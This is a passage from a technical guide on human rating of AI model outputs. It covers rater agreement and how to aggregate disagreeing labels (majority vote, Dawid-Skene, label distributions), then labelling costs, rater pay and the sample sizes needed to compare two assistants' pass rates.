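| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 1 minus the gap between two raters' scores (loss 0, tie 0.5, win 1) | 70.8% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | Macro-F1 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme |
| *MKA* | Whether work meets a criterion | Raw agreement; Fleiss' kappa | 99.8%; 0.996 |
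| Badawi and colleagues | 20 features of a conversation | Raw agreement, accepting near matches on six features | 75.6% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Which of two search systems did better | Raw agreement; Fleiss' kappa | 72.1%; 0.42 |

GDPval's 70.8% agreement rate includes agreement by chance. Two raters choosing at random would score 50% if they never called a tie, and 56% if they chose wins, ties and losses equally often. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable because GDPval's scores have an order, but alpha can handle ordered scores. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar raw agreement rate and a kappa of 0.42, which gives a rough idea of how correcting for chance would change GDPval's figure.

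Agreement in HealthBench is also lower than it looks from the macro-F1 scores. By the formula for macro-F1, a range of 0.57 to 0.73 corresponds to kappas of roughly 0.14 to 0.46. Kappa calculated from the raw labels is about 0.36, because physicians split on 22.5% of cases, while random labelling with the same share of "met" labels (77%) would have produced splits on about 35%. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite MedHELM, another medical evaluation, in which clinicians' ratings had an ICC of 0.43.

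*MKA*'s near-perfect result comes from criteria that the researchers had filtered to focus on facts, quantities and structure. For yes/no verdicts, its measure is the same as GDPval's, so the gap between 99.8% and 70.8% reflects what the experts were asked and the material they judged, and is little evidence of their quality. Badawi and colleagues' figure leaves out one of their seven reviewers, who had agreed least with the expert labels. They also report an average weighted kappa of 0.65 to 0.67 between the remaining reviewers and those expert labels, which measures accuracy against a reference more than agreement between raters of equal standing.

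Agreement also depends on which models are being tested. In GDPval it was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. An agreement rate measured on last year's models may therefore be higher than the rate for this year's.

### Shared mistakes and stable rankings

High agreement does not rule out bias, as Narayanan's crowdworkers showed. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying a bias they share. Tight deadlines, James adds, can also raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgements. A team can look for shared bias by comparing some labels with known facts or with labels from raters who have a different background.

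Low agreement doesn't always spoil a metric. In the example with few harmful outputs, each rater flagged six of the 100 outputs. They agreed on only one, but both would have reported a 6% rate of harm. Averaging over items can also make up for unreliable labels when the aim is to tell models apart. Stanford AIMS Lab gives an example in which a single graded response has a reliability of about 0.09. Using 100 responses in place of K raters in the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for their average.

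*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found something similar with three automatic safety judges and a measure of accuracy. Fleiss' kappa across the four was only 0.56, but averages over many outputs showed generally consistent trends. However, each judge was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm, so scores for a single kind of harm may depend much more on which judge the team uses.

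## How disagreement changes the score

Suppose five raters label each of ten outputs, and on every output three say "safe" and two say "unsafe". Under a majority vote, all ten outputs count as safe, so the model scores 100%. Averaging the labels gives each output a value of 0.6, so the model scores 60%. If an output counts as safe only when all five raters label it safe, the model scores 0%. Which score is right depends on why two of the five raters objected, which no agreement coefficient measures.

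Adding raters can also raise the majority score. If 60% of a population would call each output safe, the score averages 68% with five random raters per output and 98% with 101.

### Why raters disagree

Raters disagree for four main reasons, and collecting more labels has a different effect on each.

| Cause | Evidence for it | What more labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Slips, such as misreading or clicking the wrong button | Raters make mistakes even on items that nobody disputes, and correct them on a second look | A majority vote comes closer to the right answer |
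| Unclear instructions | Raters' written reasons show different readings of a rule, and the split shrinks after a revision | The score settles on a mixture of answers to different questions |
| Several defensible labels | Raters tick more than one label when the form allows it | The score settles on whichever label raters tend to pick when torn |
| Different values or knowledge | Raters repeat their own labels, and the same people side together on similar items | The score settles on the split in the population the raters came from |

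Identifying the cause of a disagreement usually takes more than one kind of evidence. A rater who changes their label on a repeated item may have made a mistake, or may find both labels reasonable. Giving raters the relevant facts can separate differences in knowledge from differences in values. Two raters who disagree about a legal deadline should agree once both have read the law, but more reading is unlikely to settle whether a joke is cruel.

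Items with an undisputed answer show how often raters make mistakes. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels on each of 4,645 items. In two of its three parts, crowdworkers read a short text and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. About one item in ten was a hidden check on which more than 95% of earlier raters had agreed. Accuracy on the checks levelled off at about 92%, so roughly 8% of labels on easy items were mistakes.

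Slips at that 8% rate can explain some splits but not others. One text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither". The other seven are about as many as slips would produce. Another text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with it. The new raters split 50–50 between "definitely correct" and "neither", which slips alone cannot explain.

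The 100 new labels changed the majority answer on 25% and 32% of the items in these two parts. Nie and colleagues had chosen items on which only three of the original five raters agreed, so the figures show how unreliable a 3–2 vote is and overstate how often the majority answer would change on ordinary items.

The splits were also repeatable. A separate group of 100 raters labelled 200 items from each part of the dataset, and their label shares were close to the original group's (a distance of 0.04 to 0.07, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). This rules out chance as the main cause of the splits, but not unclear instructions. Under the guide, uncertain raters had to choose the best category, and a new group reading the same guide might resolve its uncertainty in the same way. Even with 100 raters in each group, the two groups' majority labels differed on 3% to 14% of items,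 depending on the part of the dataset.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose that every output really is either acceptable or unacceptable, and that each label is right with probability q. If the true pass rate is p, raters correctly accept a share pq of the outputs and mistakenly accept a share (1 − p)(1 − q). Together these give

measured pass rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

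The term 1 − q is the same for both assistants, so it cancels when the team subtracts one pass rate from the other:

measured gap = (2q − 1) × true gap.

At q = 0.9, assistant A's pass rate falls from 80% to 74% and B's from 75% to 70%, so the gap shrinks from five points to four. The team then needs about 1.8 times as many labels to have the same chance of detecting the gap. At q = 0.5, the raters are guessing and the gap disappears.

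Taking the mean of more labels does not restore the lost point. With five raters per output, the two scores are steadier but still centre on 74% and 70%. A majority vote recovers most of the lost point. If raters make mistakes independently, a vote among three is right 97.2% of the time and gives a measured gap of 4.7 points, while a vote among five is right 99.1% of the time and gives 4.9. Majority voting is therefore better when outputs have a correct label and raters sometimes make mistakes, but it distorts the average judgement when people hold different opinions. It also does not help if all the raters misread the same outputs.

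Raters may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that raters flag, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that they leave unflagged. The measured rate of harm is

true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

If 1% of outputs are truly harmful, a rater with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would on average flag about 3.9% of outputs, 0.9% correctly and 2.97% falsely. This measured rate is nearly four times the true one, and more than three-quarters of the flagged outputs are harmless. If a new version of the model halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 3.4%. When harms are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate far more than missed cases do. A majority vote among three such raters with independent errors would lower the measured rate from 3.9% to 1.2%.

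These formulas assume that raters are equally accurate on both models. Suppose 10% of A's outputs and 12% of B's are harmful, but the harm in B's is subtler, so raters catch 90% of A's harmful outputs and only 70% of B's. Even with no false alarms, A appears harmful more often, at 9.0% against 8.4%.

### Keeping the distribution or asking an expert

A team can keep the full distribution of labels for each output instead of reducing it to one value. An average acceptance rate of 60% could come from ten outputs that each split the raters 60–40, or from six outputs that everyone accepts and four that everyone rejects. A developer can fix the four rejected outputs, but may be unable to please everyone when raters split on all ten.

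The full distribution of labels is also useful when labels serve as reference answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives the example of an item on which 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third. Scoring against the majority label treats the 30% and 10% answers as equally wrong, although three times as many people chose the former.

In expert adjudication, an expert decides the final label, often only for items on which raters disagreed. For the ten outputs in the opening example, the result could be anything from 0% to 100%. Adjudication is appropriate when the expert knows something the raters do not, such as the platform's policy. Reviewing only the disputed items saves time, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all the raters made.

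### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same influence. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each rater's reliability from the labels themselves, without an answer key. For yes/no labels it works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each output as a first guess at its true label.
2. Estimate how often each rater accepts outputs that seem acceptable, and how often they accept outputs that seem unacceptable.
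3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each output is acceptable, given the labels it received.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An output with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an acceptable output and 0.3 of an unacceptable one.
5. Give each output its more probable label.

Suppose that the method currently estimates that 80% of outputs are acceptable. Rater 1 accepts 95% of acceptable outputs and 10% of unacceptable ones. Raters 2 and 3 are lenient, and each accepts 90% of acceptable outputs and 60% of unacceptable ones. Rater 1 rejects a new output and the other two accept it. Step 3 compares two products:

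- acceptable: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0324
- unacceptable: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0648

The probability that the output is acceptable is 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0648), or one third. Approval from the two lenient raters is weak evidence, because they also accept most bad outputs. A majority vote scores this output 1, the mean scores it 0.67, and Dawid-Skene scores it 0.

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) propose skipping the final step and using the probability itself, here 0.33, as the output's value. A model's score is the average of these values. They want a ranking of models that changes little when some raters drop out.

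STABLEVAL showed its clearest gain on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbots' answers, which Bonagiri and colleagues converted into ratings of single answers. The 65 raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses. STABLEVAL raised every model's score compared with majority vote, by up to 14.4 points out of 100, but the order of the six models stayed the same. When they removed raters at random, a model's rank varied by 0.20 places on average with STABLEVAL and 0.26 with majority vote. On two datasets with higher agreement, each comparing only two systems, every method gave the same ranking, and removing raters never changed it.

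STABLEVAL has trouble with small datasets. On a set of medical summaries with two raters and 78 labels, it changed the ranks of five of the six systems, and its ranking was less stable than the majority vote's. The paper's simulations, where the true scores are known, show a similar weakness. The figures below are typical errors in a model's score, in points out of 100, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors.

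| Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Dawid-Skene was the most accurate throughout, and at three labels per item STABLEVAL did worse than a simple vote. On this evidence, a team that wants to recover correct answers has little reason to prefer STABLEVAL. The simulations suit both methods, because they contain a true answer for every item.

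Both methods assume that such an answer exists and that raters make mistakes independently. If the same two raters object to all ten outputs in the opening example, Dawid-Skene estimates that every output is safe and that those two raters are always wrong. But they may belong to a group that the outputs insult. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models could hide genuine minority views when the assumptions don't hold.

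### How the choice of panel moves the score

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a safety score can depend on who gives the labels. In the more detailed part of the dataset, 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining labels, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

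An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The rate of unsafe conversations is therefore 26 percentage points higher under the expert labels. Random slips are unlikely to explain the difference, because each conversation had 104 raters. The experts write the rating rules, so they may have recognised violations that the public missed, or applied a stricter policy than the public would want.

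The way Aroyo and colleagues combined the answers also affects the rate. Each rater answered 16 safety questions, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. If a rater had an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, they would flag 15% of safe conversations.

Agreement varied between demographic groups, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters scored highest on a measure of inter-rater reliability, while white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. Each group had only 13 to 25 members. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics influence perceptions of safety more than others. They also cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave toxicity ratings that differed significantly from those of raters in neither group.

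Such differences make the score depend on the mix of raters. Suppose one group would accept 80% of a model's outputs and another 60%. A panel with equal numbers from both gives a pass rate of 70%, while a panel with one rater in ten from the stricter group gives 78%. The DICES researchers aimed for equal numbers across combinations of age group and ethnicity. This makes groups easier to compare, but the panel does not match the US population. To estimate the public's average judgement from such a panel, a team should weight each group's mean by that group's share of the public. It should also report the group means.

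Scoring models against the distribution of human labels instead of the majority label can change which model ranks first. On the ChaosNLI items drawn from the MNLI dataset, the language model RoBERTa-large matched the new majority label most often, on 64% of items. BERT-base matched it on 56%, but its predicted probabilities were closest to the distribution of human labels. Its distance from that distribution was 0.306, against 0.311 for RoBERTa-large, and giving every label the same probability did slightly better than either model (0.302). The reversal is therefore weak evidence about which model understood people better. The models also date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may behave differently.

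Disputed items had a larger effect on the scores themselves. The models tested in ChaosNLI were right about 90% of the time on the items with the most agreement and little better than chance on those with the least. Dropping disputed items from such a test would raise every model's score.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 labels per item for open-ended chatbot requests and found a similar pattern. Automatic judges and the models used to score outputs during training matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the raters, even when the responses were of similar average quality. Part of this drop may be unavoidable, because widely spread ratings give a noisier average. Still, a judge that performs well on items with clear answers may do much worse on matters of taste.

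Keeping the distribution of labels can also make real differences easier to detect. In simulations based on DICES, Pandita and colleagues compared a model that labelled conversations as people do with a copy that had 30% of its labels randomly altered. They needed 5,000 human labels to tell the two apart when they measured accuracy against the most common label, but only 1,000 when they measured distance from the label distribution.

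### When a rater would accept more than one label

A rater may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for the same output, for example because the guide does not say whether quoting an insult counts. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. If the form allows only one answer, it does not show that the rater found both reasonable.

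In an illustration by Guerdan and colleagues, 20% of raters accept only "yes" for an item, 50% accept only "no" and 30% accept both. If raters must choose one answer and those who accept both choose at random, 35% of the labels will be "yes" and 65% "no". Yet half of the raters consider "yes" reasonable, and 80% consider "no" reasonable. Raters who each accept only one answer could produce the same 35–65 split, so a team can't distinguish the two cases by collecting more forced-choice labels. Guerdan and colleagues prove that a team can recover the full pattern of which answers raters accept only if the task instructions specify what to do when several answers fit.

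This can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose that, averaged over A's outputs, 80% of raters consider only the label "acceptable" valid and 20% consider only "unacceptable" valid. For B, those figures are 65% and 15%, and the remaining 20% consider both labels valid.

| What raters do when both labels seem reasonable | A's pass rate | B's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 80% | 75% |
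| Always choose "acceptable" | 80% | 85% |
| Always choose "unacceptable" | 80% | 65% |

The labelers have the same opinions of the outputs in every row. The rows differ only in how labelers usually resolve doubt, and this moves B from 15 points behind A to 5 points ahead.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how forcing raters to choose one label affects the choice of an automatic judge, using 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. On a toxicity task, the best judge ranked seventh of eight when scored against forced-choice labels. However, the researchers asked the models, not people, which labels they would accept, then tried a range of assumptions about people based on the models' answers. The experiments therefore show that the problem can be serious, but not how often it is with human raters. When few raters found more than one label reasonable, comparing distributions of ordinary forced-choice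 labels worked nearly as well as the researchers' proposed method.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The team can then decide how to count "maybe". A platform that filters toxic posts might count it as toxic, unless removing harmless posts is a bigger concern. For longer lists of options, raters can tick every label that fits, although this takes more thought and may cost more. If the team already has forced-choice labels, it can collect both kinds of answer on a small sample and use them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as complete data.

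### Is disagreement noise or part of what to measure?

People who treat disagreement as noise assume that each output has a correct label that careful raters would find. The headphones item supports this view, since a clear answer emerged once enough people had rated it. So do the hidden checks, where raters got about 8% of easy items wrong. If slips like these count as opinions, the score overstates how divided people are and understates the difference between good and bad models.

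The opposing view is that disagreement is often information about the output. Nie and colleagues argue that researchers should compare models with the distribution of human opinion, especially in tasks about how people ordinarily understand language. Aroyo and colleagues describe differences between raters as diversity and reject the assumption that they are a bias to remove. On this view, it is misleading to give ten outputs a score of 100% when two in five people consider each one unsafe.

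Repeatable disagreement is not always worth preserving. If 40% of the public believes a medical myth, every new panel will show the same split, but a chatbot that repeats the myth will still be wrong.

To tell mistakes from differences of opinion, the team can record everyone's original labels, then show a few raters the relevant facts and the other side's reasons. Raters who then change their labels probably missed something, while those who don't are more likely to hold a different view. Some people do so because of social pressure, so the team should ask raters why they changed their labels and calculate the score from the original ones.

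Which view is appropriate depends on the target.

| What the team wants to know | How to treat disagreement | How to value each output |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer factually correct? | As noise | Outside evidence if it exists; otherwise expert labels, a majority vote or Dawid-Skene |
| Does the output break a written policy? | As noise, or a sign that the policy is unclear | A decision by someone who knows the policy |
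| Would most users accept it? | As opinion, but only the larger side counts | A majority vote among many raters |
| How acceptable is it to users on average? | As part of the measurement | The mean, weighted to match the users |
| Does it offend a particular group? | As part of the measurement | The mean among members of that group |
| How divided are people about it? | As the thing to measure | The full label distribution |

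The team comparing A and B wants the public's average judgement, so it should use the mean. Labellers' mistakes also affect the mean, so the team has to limit them with clear instructions and hidden checks.

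## What a label costs

The cost of a label includes the rater's time, platform fees, and the work of writing the guide and training the raters. The team also pays for some labels that it discards after quality checks.

### From minutes to a budget

The cost of the main labels is

cost = N × K × hours per label × hourly pay × (1 + overhead) / usable share,

where overhead is platform fees and management as a share of pay, and the usable share is the fraction of labels that pass the quality checks. Suppose the team wants three usable labels on each of 500 outputs, and each label takes four minutes. That makes 1,500 labels and 100 hours of work. At $50 an hour the raters earn $5,000, and an overhead of 25% brings the bill to $6,250. If 80% of the labels are usable, the team divides by 0.8 and gets about $7,800, or $5.21 per usable label. Adding 20% instead of dividing by 0.8 would give only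 $7,500, which is too little, because the team has to buy 1,875 labels to keep 1,500.

Other costs depend little or not at all on the number of labels. The amounts below the first row are invented to illustrate how quickly these costs add up.

| Part of the budget | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main labels | As above | $7,812 |
| Writing and revising the guide | 40 hours at $75 | $3,000 |
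| Pilot | 50 outputs × 5 raters × 4 minutes, at $62.50 an hour with overhead | $1,042 |
| Training | 15 raters × 1 hour, at $62.50 | $938 |
| Expert decisions on disputed outputs | 150 outputs × 6 minutes, at $100 an hour | $1,500 |
| Total | | $14,292 |

The team comparing assistants A and B could leave out the expert decisions, since it wants the public's average judgement.

The formula is also a quick way to check other people's budgets. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates that human labels on about 42,000 lines of lyrics would cost A$87,500, assuming three raters per song, each labeling 120 lines an hour for A$25 an hour. One pass through the lines takes 350 hours and costs A$8,750, so three raters would cost A$26,250. The published total is ten times the cost of one pass, apparently because the paper multiplied by the ten people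 to be hired instead of the three who would label each song.

### What projects have spent

Few papers publish an itemised bill. For their study of mental-health support by chatbots, Badawi and colleagues spent $10,528 on 218 hours of work:

- $2,500 (40 hours) on expert calibration and writing the manual
- $1,500 (15 hours) on introducing the reviewers to the task and on reliability workshops
- $6,528 (163 hours) on the main labelling, which produced 4,924 judgements

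Preparation therefore took 38% of the money. The main labelling cost $1.33 per judgement, and preparation raised that to $2.14. With twice as many judgements and the same preparation, the cost per judgement would have been $1.73. The hours look low, though, because they work out to two minutes per judgement, which is very little time to score a reply on 15 features and highlight the evidence. Most replies also had only one reviewer.

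Preparation also took a large share of the budget in a much cheaper project. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people on Prolific £9 an hour to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech. The raters earned £18 for a test, £54 for a pilot and £162 for the main task, so nearly a third of their pay was for preparation. Prolific's fee added £77.92, a third of total pay, so the 25% overhead in the worked example may be too low. The whole study cost $416, or 8.3 cents per comment.

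Discarding labels can change which raters are cheapest. In Hartmann's study of the word "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 labels and local students cost $68.75. Hartmann then discarded 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised the price of their usable labels to $93.33 per 100. Comparing that price with the students' $68.75 is unfair to the crowdworkers, because the selection rule was designed to drop at least half of all raters and kept only two of the seven students. Counted the same way, the students' usable labels would have cost about $241 per 100. Hartmann also reports the cost per 100 correct labels, which was lower for the crowdworkers ($59.82 against $85.13). That figure is of limited use to a team without an answer key, which can't tell which labels are correct.

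Other projects give enough detail to work out a price per label:

- Ke and colleagues spent $4,078 on the 52,500 labels in their main round and the pilots before it. If a label took half a minute, the cost was about $9 an hour.
- In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd labels on one example cost £0.41 in total, including fees. Crowdworkers finished each study within two days. Students worked for course credit and took several weeks.
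- For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in China, two law graduates each spent 15 hours deciding whether 800 requests for advice contained enough information. They earned $15 an hour.
- *RAVEL* (2026) paid writing experts $10 to score nine texts by language models.
- For *ORCA* (2026), a test of how well models translate data-science code, experts produced and checked translations at $24 an hour. Checking took 15 minutes for a small task and an hour for a whole project. The work came to about 1,400 hours, or $33,600.
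- Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, assume that a medical expert takes five minutes per label and costs $500 an hour. The paper cites $500 as the upper end for cancer specialists, so this is closer to a ceiling than a typical price.

| Source | Work | Cost per label | What the cost includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Sorting short texts and images | $0.08 | Whole labelling project, with pilot |
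| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Hate speech in short comments | $0.08 | Pay, test, pilot and fee |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Sentiment in short texts | £0.14 | Pay and fee |
| *LexPilot* | Completeness of legal requests | $0.28 | Pay |
| *RAVEL* | Quality of written texts | $1.11 | Pay |
| Badawi and colleagues | Many features of a chatbot's reply | $2.14 | Pay, manual and training |
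| *ORCA* | Checking translated code | $6 to $24 | Pay for checking only |
| Unell and colleagues | Medical text | $41.67 | Assumed time and rate, no overhead |

The most expensive label costs about 500 times as much as the cheapest. Several of these projects labelled comments, requests or human work instead of model outputs, but the formula uses the time and hourly rate in the same way.

### What raters are offered and what they earn

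Advertised pay for work on AI models is now far above crowdwork rates. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. The same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for evaluating software. AITraining.jobs is a commercial job board that may earn a commission when readers sign up through its links. Workers may not have received the advertised rates, and many of the jobs involve training models rather than evaluating them.

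Press reports show similarly high offers for specialists. In October, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. These are the top rates for particular openings, so they aren't a reliable guide to what a lawyer usually costs.

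Rates also vary by platform. For medicine and nursing, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in seniority and country, since the category covers both surgeons and nursing students, but it is still large enough to make getting several quotes worthwhile. A client should also expect to pay more than the advertised wage, because the platform has to cover its own costs.

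Workers report much lower pay. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the US. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and they were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A worker with the median wage and paid hours who also waited three unpaid hours a week would effectively earn $13.59 an hour. Training was unpaid for 26% of workers, and qualification tests for 53%. The two groups recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

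Interviews give similar results. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters interviewed more than 50 people, most of whom wrote prompts or evaluated outputs. One British worker on the platform Outlier earned $15 an hour for 36 hours but nothing for 12 hours of training, or $11.25 an hour overall. Outlier workers in Portugal, the US and Germany roughly estimated that they earned between $4 and $7 an hour once they counted unpaid work. Outlier did not answer the reporters' specific questions.

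| Raters | Hourly rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in China (*LexPilot*) | $7 | Paid |
| Law graduates in China (*LexPilot*) | $15 | Paid |
| Crowdworkers on Prolific (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*; Hartmann) | £9; £15 | Paid |
| US data workers (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) | $15 | Median that workers reported |
| Data scientists with 5 to 10 years' experience (*ORCA*) | $24 | Paid |
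| Trainee clinicians (Badawi and colleagues) | $40 | Main labelling cost divided by hours |
| Software evaluators (AITraining.jobs) | $60 | Advertised median |
| Physicists; civil rights lawyers (PYMNTS) | $170; $400 | Highest advertised |

*ORCA*'s experienced data scientists earned less than half the median pay advertised for software evaluation. A team that budgets from job listings alone may therefore overestimate what raters receive, but it may struggle to recruit if it copies the rates in research papers.

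Poor working conditions can also affect the labels. Of the surveyed workers who had to meet a target time per task, more than half told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the target was often too short for accurate work. The survey did not measure accuracy, but raters who lose money by reading carefully have a reason to skim. A team can use its pilot to set the expected time per task, and it can pay raters for training. In the worked example, an hour of paid training for 15 raters adds $938, or 12% of the cost of the main labels.

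Paying only for accepted labels would reduce the budget because raters would not be paid for discarded work. Mindrift, another platform, pays workers per accurately completed task instead of per hour, according to a 2025 investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. For questions of opinion, such a rule could also reduce pay for raters who honestly hold minority views.

### Why long outputs cost more

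Longer outputs cost more to label because every rater has to read them. Suppose raters read 240 words a minute and need another minute to decide. With the pay, overhead and usable share from the worked example, each minute costs about $1.30. A label on a 400-word answer then takes 2.7 minutes and costs $3.47, while one on a 10,000-word transcript takes about 43 minutes and costs $56. Three labels on each of 500 outputs would cost about $5,200 for the short answers and $83,000 for the transcripts.

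Transcripts of this length are common when the model works as an agent. An agent transcript records the steps the model took during a task, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. Reading the transcript is often easier than checking the work, because the rater may have to open those files or run the code to find out whether the work is right. *ORCA*'s checkers needed four times as long for a whole project as for a small task, since they had to test how several files worked together. Long technical work also tends to require specialists, who have a higher hourly rate.

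Raters can save time by judging only the finished work. That is reasonable when the team cares only about the result, but raters would miss that an agent deleted someone's files before producing a correct report. A summary of the transcript would be quicker to read than the full transcript, but raters could then judge only what the summary includes.

### Costs per item and costs per label

The team pays some costs once for each item, however many people label it. These include writing or collecting the prompt, running the model, removing the model's name and finding the sources that raters need to check facts. Each additional label on the same item brings another rater's reading time, pay and platform fee. The full budget is therefore

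total cost = fixed costs + N × (cost per item + K × cost per label).

*LexPilot* shows both kinds of cost. The researchers paid 16 undergraduates $560 to write 800 requests for legal advice, or 70 cents each, and each expert judgement of a request cost 28 cents. A request with one judgement therefore costs 98 cents, and a second judgement adds 29%. The increase is much larger when items cost almost nothing to prepare. If a prompt from a user log costs 10 cents to prepare and a label costs $5.21, a second label nearly doubles the total. If an expert spends two and a half hours building and checking the item, as for *ORCA*'s larger tasks, the item costs $60 before labelling, and a second label at $5.21 adds only 8%.

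This ratio matters when a team chooses K. Adding a rater is a cheap way to learn more from an existing output when items are expensive, but if items are cheap, the same money buys nearly as many labels on new outputs.

Expert decisions on disputed items don't fit neatly into either group, because the team pays for them once per disputed item but more raters produce more disputes. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of accepting any output, two raters will disagree on 32% of outputs, three on 48% and five on 67%. If the team sends every disputed output to an expert, adding a third rater can therefore cost more than the price of the extra label.

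The team can also save reading time by giving one rater several outputs for the same prompt. Badawi and colleagues' reviewers judged five models' replies to a message before moving on, and each of *RAVEL*'s experts scored all nine texts written from one instruction. If a prompt takes 1.25 minutes to read and each reply takes 1.5 minutes to judge, five separate raters would need a total of 13.75 minutes for five replies, while one rater would need 8.75, a saving of 36%. However, a strict rater then lowers all five scores together, and a brilliant first reply may make the next one look worse. Showing the replies in random order keeps that contrast from consistently favouring one model.

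## How many outputs to label

In the simplest design, one rater labels each output (K = 1). The uncertainty of the pass rate then depends only on the rate itself and the number of outputs, N, so a team can choose N before labeling starts.

### The margin of error of a pass rate

The standard error of a pass rate, √(p(1 − p) / N), follows from the variance of a single label, p(1 − p). The variances of independent labels add, so the number of accepted outputs has variance N × p(1 − p). Dividing that number by N to get the pass rate divides the variance by N², leaving p(1 − p) / N. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

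With 400 outputs and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.16 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. In about 95% of studies, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 3.9 percentage points.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels because N is under a square root. Sampled outputs that score above and below the true average partly cancel out, so the total error only doubles when there are four times as many labels. Dividing that total by four times as many outputs halves the error of the average. The costs below use the $5.21 per usable label from the earlier budget.

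| Outputs labelled | 95% margin at a pass rate of 80% | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | $521 |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | $2,084 |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 points | $8,336 |
| 6,400 | ±1.0 point | $33,344 |

To plan for a given margin, the team can rearrange the formula to N = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin². If the pass rate is near 80%, a margin of three points requires 683 outputs. A team with no estimate of the pass rate should use p = 0.5, the worst case, which gives 1,067.

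### Comparing A with B

Comparing two pass rates usually takes more labels than estimating one. The team wants to detect A's five-point lead (80% against 75%). It will call a difference significant if the 95% confidence interval around it excludes zero, so the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant difference when the lead is real, and 80% is a common minimum.

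The measured difference varies around the true one, and in 80% of studies it is no more than 0.84 standard errors too low. To reach 80% power, the true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If A and B answer separate sets of N prompts, their variances add, and

N = 2.80² × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 outputs per assistant.

The team can do much better by giving both assistants the same prompts. Suppose the two verdicts differ on 15% of prompts:

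| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 70% | 10% |
| A rejected | 5% | 15% |

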